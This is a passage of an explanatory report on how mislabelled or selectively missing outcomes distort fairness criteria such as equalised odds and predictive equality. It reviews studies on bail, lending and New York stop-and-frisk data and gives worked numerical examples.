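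Wang and colleagues state, to the contrary, that if the noise rates are the same in every group, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels also satisfies it on the true ones. But their proof assumes that among people with the same recorded label, the flag is unrelated to the true label. The court would then flag hidden positives as often as true negatives, which can't happen if the score works and the labelling mistakes are unrelated to it. The assumption also conflicts with their description of the noise, in which mistakes depend only on a person's group and true label. Under that description, equal noise rates are enough for equalised odds to carry over to the true labels if the groups also have the same base rate, but generally not otherwise.

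Group size may also matter. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept each model fixed and randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in the data used to audit it. They looked mainly at calibration error, which changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest on every dataset. In one income task, flipping 10% of the labels changed calibration error by at least 20%. They report a similar pattern for other measures, including false positive rates, and attribute it to the small number of cases in the smallest groups. Differences in base rates and in the score's accuracy are probably part of the explanation too, because small numbers make any estimate more erratic but group size doesn't appear in the identity.

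### Which criteria survive which mistakes

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) compares several fairness criteria for a lender who chooses the most profitable cut-offs for an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. The paper counts an applicant who deserves the loan as a "positive", so its true positive rate parity is predictive equality in this report, and its false positive rate parity is equal true positive rates.

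Two kinds of labelling mistake, both unrelated to the score, affect the equalised rates differently. In the first, an earlier decision-maker labels some creditworthy members of the disadvantaged group as bad risks. These are negatives recorded as positives, so predictive equality (equal false positive rates) still holds, but equality of true positive rates fails. In the second, the decision-maker labels some bad risks in the advantaged group as creditworthy. These are positives recorded as negatives, so predictive equality fails, but equality of true positive rates still holds. Equalised odds requires both rates to match, so it generally fails in either case.

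They also consider demographic parity, which requires the lender to refuse the same share of each group. It survives both kinds of mistake.

| Mistake in one group, unrelated to the score | Predictive equality | Equal true positive rates | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives recorded as negatives | Fails | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| Negatives recorded as positives | Survives | Fails | Fails | Survives |
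| Both | Fails | Fails | Fails | Survives |

Even when the groups' true rates still match, wrong labels influence which common rate the lender chooses. When some creditworthy members of the disadvantaged group are recorded as bad risks, lending to that group seems less profitable than it is. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that, under either predictive equality or demographic parity, the lender then refuses more people in both groups, including the group whose labels are correct, and makes less money. Without a fairness constraint, only the mislabelled group's cut-off would move. They point out that this gives a lender who has adopted a fairness constraint an extra reason to fix the labels.

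Demographic parity still holds when labels are wrong because it doesn't use labels to compare the groups. Changing a label doesn't change anyone's score, so it doesn't change how many people are above the cut-off. In the example with 100 missing rearrests, the court flagged 400 of the 1,000 people in each group before the adjustment, and that count would have been the same whatever the records showed about rearrests. This isn't much of a reason to prefer demographic parity, though, because it ignores correct labels too. If one group really has twice the base rate of the other, the court still has to flag the same share of each.

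Demographic parity can also fail if the scores themselves are wrong. Liao and Naghizadeh simulated a lender whose data understated the scores of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity and predictive equality failed, but true positive rates stayed equal because the scores of people who were not creditworthy were correct.

Liao and Naghizadeh tested the labelling results on three datasets, treating the existing labels as correct and then adding errors. The first was the American credit score data that Hardt and colleagues used, restricted to Black and white borrowers. Liao and Naghizadeh lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers, chose cut-offs from the altered data, and applied them to the original data. They allowed a gap of up to one percentage point between the groups. The gaps for predictive equality and demographic parity stayed small, while the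 gap in true positive rates grew to about four points. Equalised odds held up fairly well on this dataset, but not on the other two. A lender with no fairness constraint would have refused every Black applicant even at fairly low rates of mislabelling, and every constraint prevented this.

The other two datasets were Adult, with women as the disadvantaged group, and the German credit data, with people under 30 as the disadvantaged group. Here Liao and Naghizadeh imposed the constraints during training instead of adjusting cut-offs afterwards, though they argue that the same reasoning applies. They fitted a straight line to the gap between the groups as the share of flipped labels increased. This table shows how many percentage points the gap grew for every additional 10% of the relevant labels that they flipped:

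| Flipped labels | Predictive equality | Equal true positive rates | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: women's negatives | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Adult: men's positives | 5.44 | 0.28 | 5.75 | 0.01 |
| German: under-30s' negatives | 0.68 | 1.87 | 1.31 | −0.15 |
| German: over-30s' positives | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.66 | −0.05 |

The Adult results fit the theory well. Hiding positives among the men did nearly thirty times as much damage to predictive equality as mislabelling negatives among the women. In the German data, hiding positives among the over-30s should have broken predictive equality but hardly affected it. Liao and Naghizadeh explain that people over 30 with bad credit made up only 15% of the dataset, compared with 44% for those with good credit, so there were few positives to hide. The classifier also already accepted 92% of the creditworthy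 applicants in one age group and 85% in the other, which left little room for those rates to rise.

*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) reports a related experiment on equalised odds. In the majority group, 40% of labels were wrong, while the label error rate in the minority group varied from 0% to 45%. The further apart the two rates were, the less often the constrained model agreed with the best possible classifier about minority group members.

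### When the missed offenders are not typical

So far we have assumed that the police are equally likely to miss high scorers and low scorers. This kind of assumption is plausible for a clerk's typing mistakes, which probably have little to do with the score, but less plausible for policing. Risk scores rely heavily on past arrests, so someone who is good at avoiding arrest, or who lives where there are few police, is likely to have a short record, a low score and a good chance of avoiding arrest next time too.

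To allow for this, let *h* be the share of hidden positives whom the court flags. The identity becomes

measured FPR = (1 − *r*) × true FPR + *r* × *h*

If mistakes are unrelated to the score, *h* is the true positive rate and this is the same formula as before. If the hidden positives tend to have low scores, *h* is smaller and the measured rate is closer to the true one. This happens in one version of the typhoid example, where the older test tends to detect the same patients as the new one, so the cases it misses are harder for the new test too. The measured false alarm rate is then 16.0% instead of 17.8%, still above the true 10%. The new test also appears to detect 96% of cases when it really detects 80%. Foody shows that if a classifier and its labels share enough of their mistakes, a classifier no better than tossing a coin can do fairly well on a standard measure of accuracy.

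When *h* is below the true false positive rate, the measured rate is too low instead of too high. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, give an equivalent test that uses the measured rate, assuming that the police make no false arrests. The true false positive rate is higher than the measured one exactly when the court flags a smaller share of the hidden positives than of the recorded negatives. For white defendants in Broward County, that would be true only if COMPAS flagged fewer than about 23% of the reoffenders whom the police missed. It flagged 52% of those whom the police caught, so the missed reoffenders would have to look very different from the others, which is unlikely but possible.

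In the earlier example, each group has 400 positives and 600 negatives. If the court had flagged only 10 of B's 100 hidden positives instead of 70, with the true rates unchanged, B's measured false positive rate would be 130 out of 700, or 18.6%, and its measured true positive rate would be 90%. The score would look better for B than for A, and the analyst would lower B's cut-off to bring the measured false positive rate up to 20%. B's true false positive rate would then rise above 20%, though to no more than 21.7%, so this time the group with the incomplete records would bear more wrongful flags.

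The group with more missing rearrests can appear to have the lower false positive rate, even if both measured rates are too high. Suppose the records miss 50 of A's positives and 100 of B's, and the court flagged 70% of these missed positives in A but only 30% in B. The measured false positive rates are 155 out of 650 for A, or 23.8%, and 150 out of 700 for B, or 21.4%. The true rate is still 20% in both groups. A therefore seems to need a higher cut-off, but raising it would leave B with the higher true rate.

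To predict which group the adjustment will favour, the analyst therefore needs to know both which group's offenders the police miss more often and what scores the missed offenders had. The validation data cannot show those scores, because they label missed offenders as negatives, the same as people who did not offend.

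## What happens when outcomes are recorded for only some people?

A reoffender whom the police never catch is wrongly labelled as not having reoffended, whereas a defendant who stays in jail until the case ends has no label. *The Selective Labels Problem* attributes missing labels to earlier human decisions. They also occur outside bail and lending. For example, police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying a weapon only if they stop and search that person. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, add the example of health care, where some outcomes are recorded only for patients who receive treatment or stay in follow-up.

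Judges and lenders mostly produce labels for people who look safe, while police produce them for people who look suspicious, so in both cases the people with labels differ from those without.

One response is the "known good-bad" approach, in which an analyst trains and tests a model on past borrowers as though they were all the applicants. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that this can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness.

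A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so a data file may show zero misconduct for everyone whom judges detained. An analyst who reads those zeros as good behaviour turns some missing labels into wrong ones, and the people with those labels become hidden positives. Suppose instead that the analyst leaves out everyone without a label, and that every remaining label is correct.

### Correct labels, wrong rates

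Groups A and B each have 600 defendants who would stay out of trouble if released. In each group, 300 of them have high scores, and the court flags every high scorer, so the actual false positive rate is 50% for both. Past judges released everyone in A. In B, they released all the low scorers but only a third of the high scorers.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True negatives whom the court flags | 300 of 600 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
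| Flagged negatives with a label | 300 | 100 |
| Unflagged negatives with a label | 300 | 300 |
| Measured false positive rate | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

The count excludes the 200 members of B whom judges jailed needlessly, so the court seems twice as hard on A as on B. The analyst can respond in two ways.

If the analyst lowers B's cut-off until B's measured rate reaches 50%, the court flags 200 of B's 400 labelled negatives, made up of all 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers. Among all of B's true negatives, it flags all 300 high scorers and 100 low scorers, or 67%. If the analyst instead raises A's cut-off until A's measured rate falls to 25%, A's true rate also falls to 25%, while B's stays at 50%. Both adjustments leave B worse off than A because judges were harsher on B in the past.

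The tool also looks more accurate than it is, since most of its mistakes about B are missing from the data. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

A short formula shows what drives the error. Let *f* be a group's true false positive rate. Let *k* be the share of its flagged negatives who have a label, divided by the share of its unflagged negatives who have one. Then

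measured FPR = *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*)

For B, *k* is one third, which gives the 25%. The measured rate is correct if *k* is 1, too low if *k* is smaller and too high if it is larger. When two groups have the same measured rate (other than 0% or 100%), their true rates match only if *k* is the same for both.

The number of missing labels does not appear in the formula. If judges had jailed nine-tenths of B at random, *k* would still be 1 and the measured rate would be right, apart from the extra sampling error in a smaller dataset. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove more generally that if a person's chance of having a label depends only on their group, rates that match in the labelled data also match in the whole population. Jailing people based on group alone therefore doesn't distort the adjustment, though it still harms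 the people jailed. The adjustment is distorted when decisions also depend on things related to the score, such as neighbourhood or prior arrests, which Kallus and Zhou think is the typical case.

### Who got the benefit of the doubt?

Kallus and Zhou start from a simple model of how cases go missing. Each person has recorded characteristics, a group and an outcome. A variable *Z* is 1 if the person is in the labelled data, and *T* is 1 if the person belongs to the population to which the rule will apply. For a lender, *Z* is 1 for the applicants whom loan officers approved and *T* is 1 for every applicant. The usual threshold adjustment equalises error rates among people with *Z* = 1. Fairness requires equal rates among people with *T* = 1. (Their "positive" is the favourable outcome, so what they call the false negative rate is the false positive rate here.)

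For each group, let Δ be the measured false positive rate minus the true one, at the cut-off which that group receives. After the adjustment, the two measured rates are equal and cancel out, which leaves

true FPR of B − true FPR of A = Δ for A − Δ for B

This is the residual unfairness. In the example, after B's cut-off is lowered, Δ is zero for A and 50 − 67 = −17 points for B, so B's true rate is 17 points higher than A's.

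To work out when the difference will go against B, Kallus and Zhou compare all of a group's negatives with those who have labels. By their definition, one set of people looks safer than another if its share above the cut-off is never larger, whichever cut-off the court picks. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. It also means you could pair the members of the two sets so that nobody in the safer-looking set has a higher risk score than their partner.

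Their strong condition is that B's labelled negatives look safer than B's negatives as a whole, while A's labelled negatives look riskier than A's negatives as a whole. In one of the groups, the labelled negatives may look the same as the rest. Kallus and Zhou call this "disparate benefit of the doubt", because past judges released harmless members of A even when they looked risky, but released harmless members of B only when they looked safe.

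Under the strong condition, Δ is never negative for A and never positive for B. No equalising cut-offs can therefore give B the lower true false positive rate, and at least one choice gives B the higher rate. If the labelled negatives differ from the other negatives in their group at every cut-off, for both groups, then B has the higher true false positive rate under every equalising rule except flagging everybody or nobody. The worked example meets the strong condition because all of A's negatives are labelled, and B's labelled negatives look safer than B's other negatives.

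Real decisions will often violate this condition, as Kallus and Zhou acknowledge. A sensible lender approves applicants who look likely to repay, whatever their group, so labelled applicants look safer than the rest in both groups. The measured false positive rate is then too low for both groups, and the question is which group's rate is further off.

Their weak condition deals with this case by requiring a range of cut-offs within which Δ for A at any cut-off is greater than Δ for B at any cut-off. If the adjustment places both groups' cut-offs inside that range, B ends up with the higher true false positive rate. The comparison has to hold for every pair of cut-offs because the two groups will usually receive different cut-offs. This requirement can be relaxed slightly if A's labelled negatives look safer than B's. Equal measured rates then always give A the lower risk cut-off, so only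 pairs in that order need checking.

| Condition | Past decisions about harmless people | Result of equalising the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Labelled members of B look safer than the rest of B; labelled members of A look riskier than the rest of A | B never has the lower true rate, and sometimes has the higher one |
| Strong, at every cut-off | The same, with a difference at every cut-off in both groups | B always has the higher true rate, unless the court flags everybody or nobody |
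| Weak | Selection may go in the same direction for both groups, but distorts B's measured rate further downwards | B has the higher true rate if both cut-offs lie within the range |
| Group alone | Judges consider nothing except group | No residual unfairness |

An analyst can't use the labelled data to test whether these conditions for predicting harm hold, because Δ contains the true rate, which the analyst doesn't know.

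Which group is harmed can also depend on a minor detail of how cases went missing. Kallus and Zhou took data on accepted credit card applicants, treated them as the whole population, and hid some. When they hid the tenth with the lowest incomes, an adjustment would, over a wide range of cut-offs, have disadvantaged people below the median age of about 32. When they hid the tenth with the lowest income per dependant, it would have disadvantaged the older half instead. Younger people in the data tended to earn less, but they also had smaller households, so income per dependant was almost unrelated to age.

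### Why "missing at random" is not enough

Labels are missing at random if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, having a label is unrelated to the outcome. A released defendant is then as likely to reoffend as a detained defendant with the same record would have been if released. A model trained only on released defendants can therefore learn the right risk scores for everyone, as long as judges released some people with each kind of record.

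The measured false positive rate can still be wrong, because it is an average over all of a group's negatives, and released defendants have a different mix of records from detained ones. In the worked example, if judges had chosen by lottery which third of B's high scorers to release, the labels would be missing at random given the score, but B's measured rate would still be 25% instead of 50%.

Missing outcomes can distort the comparison even when judges treat the groups alike. Take the invented groups from the ROC example, where cut-offs of 70% for A and 50% for B gave both a false positive rate of 16%. Suppose past judges ignored group and released each defendant with a probability of one minus the risk, so they released 90% of people with a 10% risk and 10% of people with a 90% risk. A now has 330 labelled negatives, 20 of them above the cut-off, so its measured false positive rate is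 6%. B has about 536, with 49 above the cut-off, so its measured rate is 9%. An analyst who lowers A's cut-off to close this gap will raise A's actual false positive rate to about 20%, while B's stays at 16%.

A is worse off here because its flagged negatives have higher scores than B's, so judges following a single standard released fewer of them. Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants. Members of the disadvantaged group had fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average, and the lender approved each applicant with a probability equal to that person's chance of repaying. They then equalised the false positive rates among approved applicants. At any common rate between 5% and 42%, the disadvantaged group had the higher false positive rate among all applicants. Kallus and Zhou sum up their findings as "bias in, bias out", but the simulation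 suggests that an even-handed lender can produce the same result if the groups differ in measured risk.

The assumption may also fail because a judge can see characteristics that are not in the data. Kallus and Zhou think it is appropriate in bail and lending because a judge or lender sees only a person's characteristics and not the future outcome. But Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, note that judges may use private information from the short pretrial hearing, and D'Amour makes a similar point about the "intangibles" behind human decisions. A defendant with a long record who was released may have had something in his favour, such as an employer willing to vouch for him. If so, he posed less risk than a detained defendant with the same record, and a model trained on released defendants like him will understate the risk of those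 who were detained.

Kallus and Zhou mention one exception themselves. Loan applicants who go elsewhere for a better offer are probably more creditworthy than their records suggest.

### Stop-and-frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou examined the New York police programme Stop, Question and Frisk to see how large the problem might be in practice. The programme let officers stop, question and possibly search people in public on reasonable suspicion, even without enough evidence for an arrest. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in about 90% of the stops. They had to file a report on every stop, including the location and their reasons for suspicion.

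Kallus and Zhou imagine that the police use a model to decide whom to stop and search. They trained it on people whom officers had stopped on suspicion of having an illegal weapon. The model used the precinct, the person's sex, the location and 30 recorded reasons for suspicion to estimate whether a search would find a weapon. An "innocent" person is someone on whom a search would find no weapon, and a false positive is an innocent person whom the model targets. Kallus and Zhou then chose a cut-off for each of five racial groups so that the false positive rates matched on the stop data. In a second version, they also matched the share of weapon carriers whom the model misses.

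Nobody has search results for a random sample of New Yorkers, so Kallus and Zhou had to build a stand-in for the city. They matched census data from 2010 to police precincts to find out how many people of each race lived in each precinct. They then gave each stop more or less weight, so that the mix of races and precincts in the stop data resembled the mix in the city. No weight could exceed 10. (Reweighting is also a way to repair the cut-offs, but here it serves only to estimate what the unrepaired ones would do.)

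The table shows the percentage of innocent people in each group whom the model would target:

| Group | Equal false positive rates: stop data | Equal false positive rates: city (estimate) | Equalised odds: stop data | Equalised odds: city (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
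| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

The adjustment looks perfect on the stop data, but in the estimated city population, an innocent white Hispanic person is nearly twice as likely to be targeted as an innocent white person. Equalised odds narrows the range of these rates across groups only from nine percentage points to seven. It also leaves a gap among people who carry weapons. The model misses 20% of carriers in every group on the stop data, but in the city it misses an estimated 22% of white carriers, 15% of Black carriers and 12% of white Hispanic carriers. Kallus and Zhou call the equivalent problem among the guilty "disparate suspicion".

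The city figures depend on two assumptions. One is that labels are missing at random, so that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those the police stopped were no more likely to have a weapon than those they did not stop. The other is that within each race and precinct, the people the police stopped have the same mix of all other characteristics as everyone else.

The second assumption is hard to believe. The other characteristics include the officer's reasons for the stop, such as "furtive movement" or being a known criminal, and most New Yorkers give an officer no such reason on a normal day. The estimates therefore apply to a city where everyone looks as suspicious as the people officers stopped. The 20% is not a forecast of how many innocent white Hispanic New Yorkers the model would target.

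The table shows signs of this. All but one of the city estimates are higher than the matching rates among stopped people, and none is lower. We would expect the opposite if police choose sensibly, because they would stop people who look riskier than their neighbours. The city estimates are perhaps higher because searches found weapons more often in precincts with few stops. Adjusting for how people behave, as well as where they live, would probably lower all of the city rates, but might not lower them equally.

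Each false positive rate covers one race, so the reweighting changes only the mix of precincts within that race. In the study, that change alone turned equal rates into rates that differed by up to nine points. Anyone who fits cut-offs to the stop data is therefore assuming that the police patrolled each group's neighbourhoods in comparable ways, which they did not do in New York.

### A smaller error in the bail courts

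Selective labels don't always distort a comparison this much. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) studied 595,186 cases heard by 268 New York City bail judges between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on released defendants to predict whether someone would miss a court date or be arrested again, and applied one cut-off to everyone. They measured the gap in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

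Arnold and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, extrapolating from judges with high release rates to a hypothetical judge who released everyone. The model recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for comparable Black defendants. An estimate based on released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They conclude that there is little scope for bias from selective labels in this setting.

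This study is probably better evidence about bail than the stop-and-frisk study is about policing, because it does not assume that judges used only what was in the file. The judges also released 73% of defendants, which left far fewer labels missing than in a dataset of police stops. However, the 7.9 points combine the gap among people who would have stayed out of trouble with the gap among people who would not. Only the second gap was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the combined figure is weaker evidence about false positive rates than it appears. The study also measures the error for a single cut-off, not the unfairness that remains after an adjustment.

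The missing labels may have harmed the predictions themselves more. In their 2024 paper on the same court system, Arnold and colleagues built a model that corrects for selective labels and removes the racial gap in scores among people with the same potential for misconduct. Its mean squared error was 12.1% lower than a conventional model's, which they attribute to the correction for missing outcomes.

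### Outcomes nobody saw and outcomes that never happened

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that come into being only when the decision-maker says yes. A pedestrian either has a weapon or doesn't, whether or not an officer checks, so an investigator could in principle establish the label later. A refused loan applicant never repays or defaults, because there is no loan, so there is no outcome to investigate. A lender can learn about such applicants only by lending to some of them. The paper's method can handle both kinds of missing label.

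For outcomes that never happened, the "true label" is a statement about what would have happened. D'Amour explains how statisticians write this as a potential outcome, here whether the borrower would default if the lender granted the loan. The notation assumes that the outcome may depend on the decision about that person, but not on how anyone reached the decision or on what happened to other people. It also assumes that "granting the loan" means one specific thing. Someone might repay a small loan at a low rate but default on a large one at a high rate, and a defendant might appear in court only if somebody sends a reminder. Unless the terms are specified, there may be no fact about whether such a person is a negative, and therefore about whether flagging them is a false positive.

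D'Amour points out that a lender sees only one of its two kinds of mistake. When it approves someone who defaults, the loss appears in its accounts. When it refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody observes the mistake, and the harm falls on the applicant. Predictive equality concerns this second kind of mistake.

In the extreme case, a court detains everyone it flags, so no flagged defendant ever gets a label and the measured false positive rate is zero in every group. Valdrighi and colleagues prove the equivalent result for lending, where the gap in equal opportunity among accepted applicants is always zero, however large it is among all applicants. A validation set of past cases can show false positives only because earlier judges released some people whom the new rule would flag. If the court later replaces those cases with the results of its own decisions, and its judges always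 follow the flags, the adjustment will appear to have equalised false positive rates whatever cut-offs it uses.

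## Can a fairness constraint undo biased labels by itself?

Wrong labels can mislead an adjustment, but sometimes the adjustment corrects for the wrong labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider a decision-maker who wants only accurate decisions and has no interest in fairness. They prove that if one group's data are biased in certain ways, this decision-maker should impose a fairness constraint anyway, because the constraint leads back to the rule that is most accurate on the true labels. The decision-maker doesn't even need to know how large the bias is. (They call the favourable outcome "positive", so their equal opportunity is predictive equality here.)

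### Wrongful arrests in one group

In the model, each group has a best possible rule, and the two rules may differ. Both rules flag the same share of their group and are wrong about each person with the same probability, *e*. People whom the best rule flags therefore have a risk of 1 − *e*, and everyone else has a risk of *e*. Since the flagged share is the same in both groups, their base rates are equal.

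Group A's data are correct. Group B's data can be under-represented, with some people missing and the chance of being missing possibly dependent on the outcome. They can also have labelling bias, with some people whose true outcome is negative recorded as positive. Both problems occur at random among people in B with the same true outcome.

Suppose A has 3,000 defendants and B has 1,000. Half of each group has a 20% risk of reoffending, and the other half has an 80% risk. The best rule flags the high-risk half. Now suppose the police wrongly arrest 70% of the people in B who stay out of trouble:

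| Group B | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| True negatives | 400 | 100 |
| True positives | 100 | 400 |
| Recorded negatives | 120 | 30 |
| Recorded positives | 380 | 470 |

Most low-risk people in B now have an arrest on file. A court that minimises recorded mistakes will therefore flag everyone in B, but still flag only the high-risk half of A. Measured against the true labels, the false positive rates are then 100% in B and 20% in A.

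If the court must also equalise the measured false positive rates, it can no longer do this. Blum and Stangl show that the choice comes down to three rules:

| Rule for both groups | Recorded mistakes in A | Recorded mistakes in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the high-risk half | 600 | 410 | 1,010 |
| Flag everybody | 1,500 | 150 | 1,650 |
| Flag nobody | 1,500 | 850 | 2,350 |

The court chooses the best rule even though it uses only the biased records. This works partly because the bias doesn't change B's measured false positive rate. B's 150 recorded negatives are a random sample of its 500 true negatives, and the best rule flags 30 of them, or 20%, the same as in A. The other reason is that A's labels are correct. Flagging everybody in B would remove 260 recorded mistakes there, but the constraint would then force the court to flag everybody in A too, which would add 900 mistakes.

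The constraint therefore helps only if group A is large enough. With fewer than about 870 people in A, the gain from flagging everyone in B would outweigh the loss from flagging everyone in A. The court would then flag everyone in both groups, and the constraint would have extended the harm in B to A.

The general theorem turns this comparison into two inequalities. Let *b* be B's share of the population, *s* the share of B's true negatives who remain in the data, *q* the share of its true positives who remain, and *w* the share of the remaining negatives whom the records list as positives. The constraint recovers the best rule if

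(1 − *b*)(1 − 2*e*) + *b* [(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*w*) *s* − *e* × *q*] > 0

(1 − *b*)(1 − 2*e*) + *b* [(1 − *e*) *q* − *e*(1 − 2*w*) *s*] > 0

The upper inequality ensures that the best rule beats flagging everybody, and the lower one ensures that it beats flagging nobody. The term (1 − *b*)(1 − 2*e*) is the contribution of the correct labels in A. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population, both inequalities hold for any *e* below a third, however severe the bias, as long as it doesn't completely eliminate one of B's outcomes. The theorem also assumes unlimited data.

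### Constraints that do not recover the best rule

Equalised odds fails in the example because it stops the court from choosing the best rule. That rule breaks the constraint by flagging 80% of A's recorded positives but only 470 of B's 850, or 55%, because B's recorded positives include so many harmless people. If people are missing but every remaining label is correct, equalised odds works under the same condition as predictive equality.

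Demographic parity fails when people are missing from the data. In Blum and Stangl's example, half of each group would repay a loan, and the lender can tell exactly who they are. If half of B's good borrowers are missing from the data, the best rule approves a third of B's remaining applicants and half of A's, which violates parity. Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity is also inadequate for wrong labels, but this seems mistaken. In the arrest example, the best rule flags half of each group whatever the records contain, so it satisfies parity, and it still makes fewer recorded mistakes than the alternatives.

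Another correction, reweighting, gives extra weight to B's recorded good outcomes until its base rate matches A's. This corrects for missing applicants or wrong labels alone, but can fail when both occur. Suppose 200 of B's 800 applicants would repay, and 25% of A's would too. If 400 of B's 600 defaulters are missing from the records and half of its good borrowers are recorded as defaulters, 100 of B's remaining 400 applicants are recorded as repaying. B's recorded rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. Predictive equality can handle this combination if A is large enough.

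### The same result as a pair of cut-offs

Blum and Stangl's theorem is about training a classifier, and Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, connect it to adjusting cut-offs. They first work out how the bias changes a person's apparent risk. In the arrest example, it multiplies every B member's chance of staying out of trouble by 0.3 in the records. A low-risk member's chance falls from 80% to 24%, and a high-risk member's falls from 20% to 6%, but the order of people within B stays the same. When people are also missing, the formula is more complicated but still preserves the order.

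A cut-off on recorded risk is therefore also a cut-off on true risk, at a different level. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the most accurate rule with equal false positive rates on the biased data is a separate cut-off on true risk for each group. With the numbers in the example, the court releases people whose chance of staying out of trouble is at least

A: 1 / (2 − λ/0.375)

B: 1 / (0.6 + λ/0.125)

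Here λ measures how strongly the constraint affects the cut-offs. The 0.375 and 0.125 are the shares of all defendants who are true negatives in A and in B, and the 0.6 is 2 × (1 − 0.7), where 0.7 is the share of wrongful arrests. Without a constraint, λ is zero, and the cut-off is a sensible 50% for A but 167% for B, so the court releases nobody in B. If λ is 0.1875, the cut-offs are 67% for A and 48% for B. These produce exactly the right decisions, despite looking like a double standard, because nobody's chance lies between 20% and 80%. Any other pair of cut-offs in that gap would produce the same decisions.

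Real scores have no such gap, which is probably the most serious limit of the result. Suppose risk is spread smoothly and identically in the two groups, with the group sizes and wrongful arrests unchanged. Equal false positive rates then require the same cut-off for both groups. The most accurate cut-off would be a risk of 50% on true labels, but it is about 39% on the biased records. Predictive equality holds exactly, yet the court needlessly flags everyone in both groups whose risk is between 39% and 50%. Liao and Naghizadeh proved the same effect for lenders. The constrained rule is still far better for B than the unconstrained rule, which would flag everybody in B, but it is somewhat worse for A.

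Sharma and Deshpande relax the model by letting the best rule's error rate vary from person to person, provided it stays below a common limit and the base rates remain equal. They also prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient when the error rate is constant. Their results extend to any distribution of risk, but only by comparing the constrained rule with one that may decline to decide about people in the middle. The two rules match for everyone else. A court has to decide about the people in the middle too, and they are the ones whose treatment depends on where the cut-off falls.

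A further version covers any kind of rule, as long as the best one is robust, meaning it stays the best when the risks are distorted by up to some amount ε. If nobody is missing, ε must be at least B's share of the population times the share of its negatives with wrong labels. In the arrest example, that product is 0.175. This is a demanding requirement, because a rule that stays the best under distortions of that size is already well protected against the bias.

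They also state conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule. By those conditions, it would do so in Blum and Stangl's case of missing borrowers, but that can be true only if the lender measures parity before any borrowers go missing.

Every version assumes that the best rule already has equal false positive rates on the true labels, because a constraint can't lead the court to a rule that violates it. Blum and Stangl defend their assumption of equal base rates by citing crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. This defence is reasonable for drug offences, but the court would have to know that the groups offend at similar rates, which its arrest records don't show.

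### When the mistakes run the other way

Wang and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that imposing a fairness constraint on wrong labels can ruin decisions about a group whose labels are correct. In a pretrial version of their first example, group A has 100 defendants and group B has 400, and half of each group will reoffend. One recorded characteristic identifies the reoffenders perfectly, and another is irrelevant. A's records are correct, but B's miss 140 of its 200 reoffenders. The court must use the same rule for both groups.

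The perfect rule flags every reoffender and nobody else. Measured against the records, its false positive rate is 0% in A and 41% in B, because 140 of B's 340 recorded negatives are really reoffenders. The rule therefore looks very unfair to B. Wang and colleagues' "fair" rule uses the irrelevant characteristic instead and flags half of everybody. Its measured false positive rate is 50% in both groups, but accuracy in A falls from 100% to 50%.

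They wrongly call this the best rule with equal rates. Releasing everybody also equalises the rates, with 110 recorded mistakes instead of 250. Their conclusion still holds, because any single rule with equal measured rates in this example has to flag reoffenders and harmless people equally often, which makes it useless for A as well as for B.

In the second example, a quarter of group B's labels are wrong, with some positives labelled negative and some negatives labelled positive. Applying the same rule to both groups appears to treat them equally, but it wrongly flags half of A's actual negatives and only a third of B's.

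Wang and colleagues suggest that Blum and Stangl's optimistic result holds because the label noise is uniform across groups. However, Blum and Stangl corrupt only one group's labels, as in the example with the missed reoffenders. The two cases differ in the direction of the mistakes. Random wrongful arrests leave the measured false positive rate correct, whereas missed reoffenders distort it before the court equalises it.

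Blum and Stangl's model treats the two outcomes symmetrically, so their theorem also holds with the outcomes swapped. If B's records miss some of its positives, the constraint that recovers the best rule is equal true positive rates. The perfect rule in the example satisfies that constraint on the records, since it flags every recorded reoffender in both groups. The court still would not choose it, because B makes up four-fifths of the defendants, and the perfect rule produces 140 recorded mistakes while releasing everybody produces 110. The perfect rule would produce fewer recorded mistakes than releasing everybody if A had more than 160 members.

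The shared rule also matters. With a separate rule for each group, the court could keep the perfect rule for A and match its false positive rate of 0% by releasing everyone in B. Decisions about A would still be correct, but the court would flag none of the 200 reoffenders in B.

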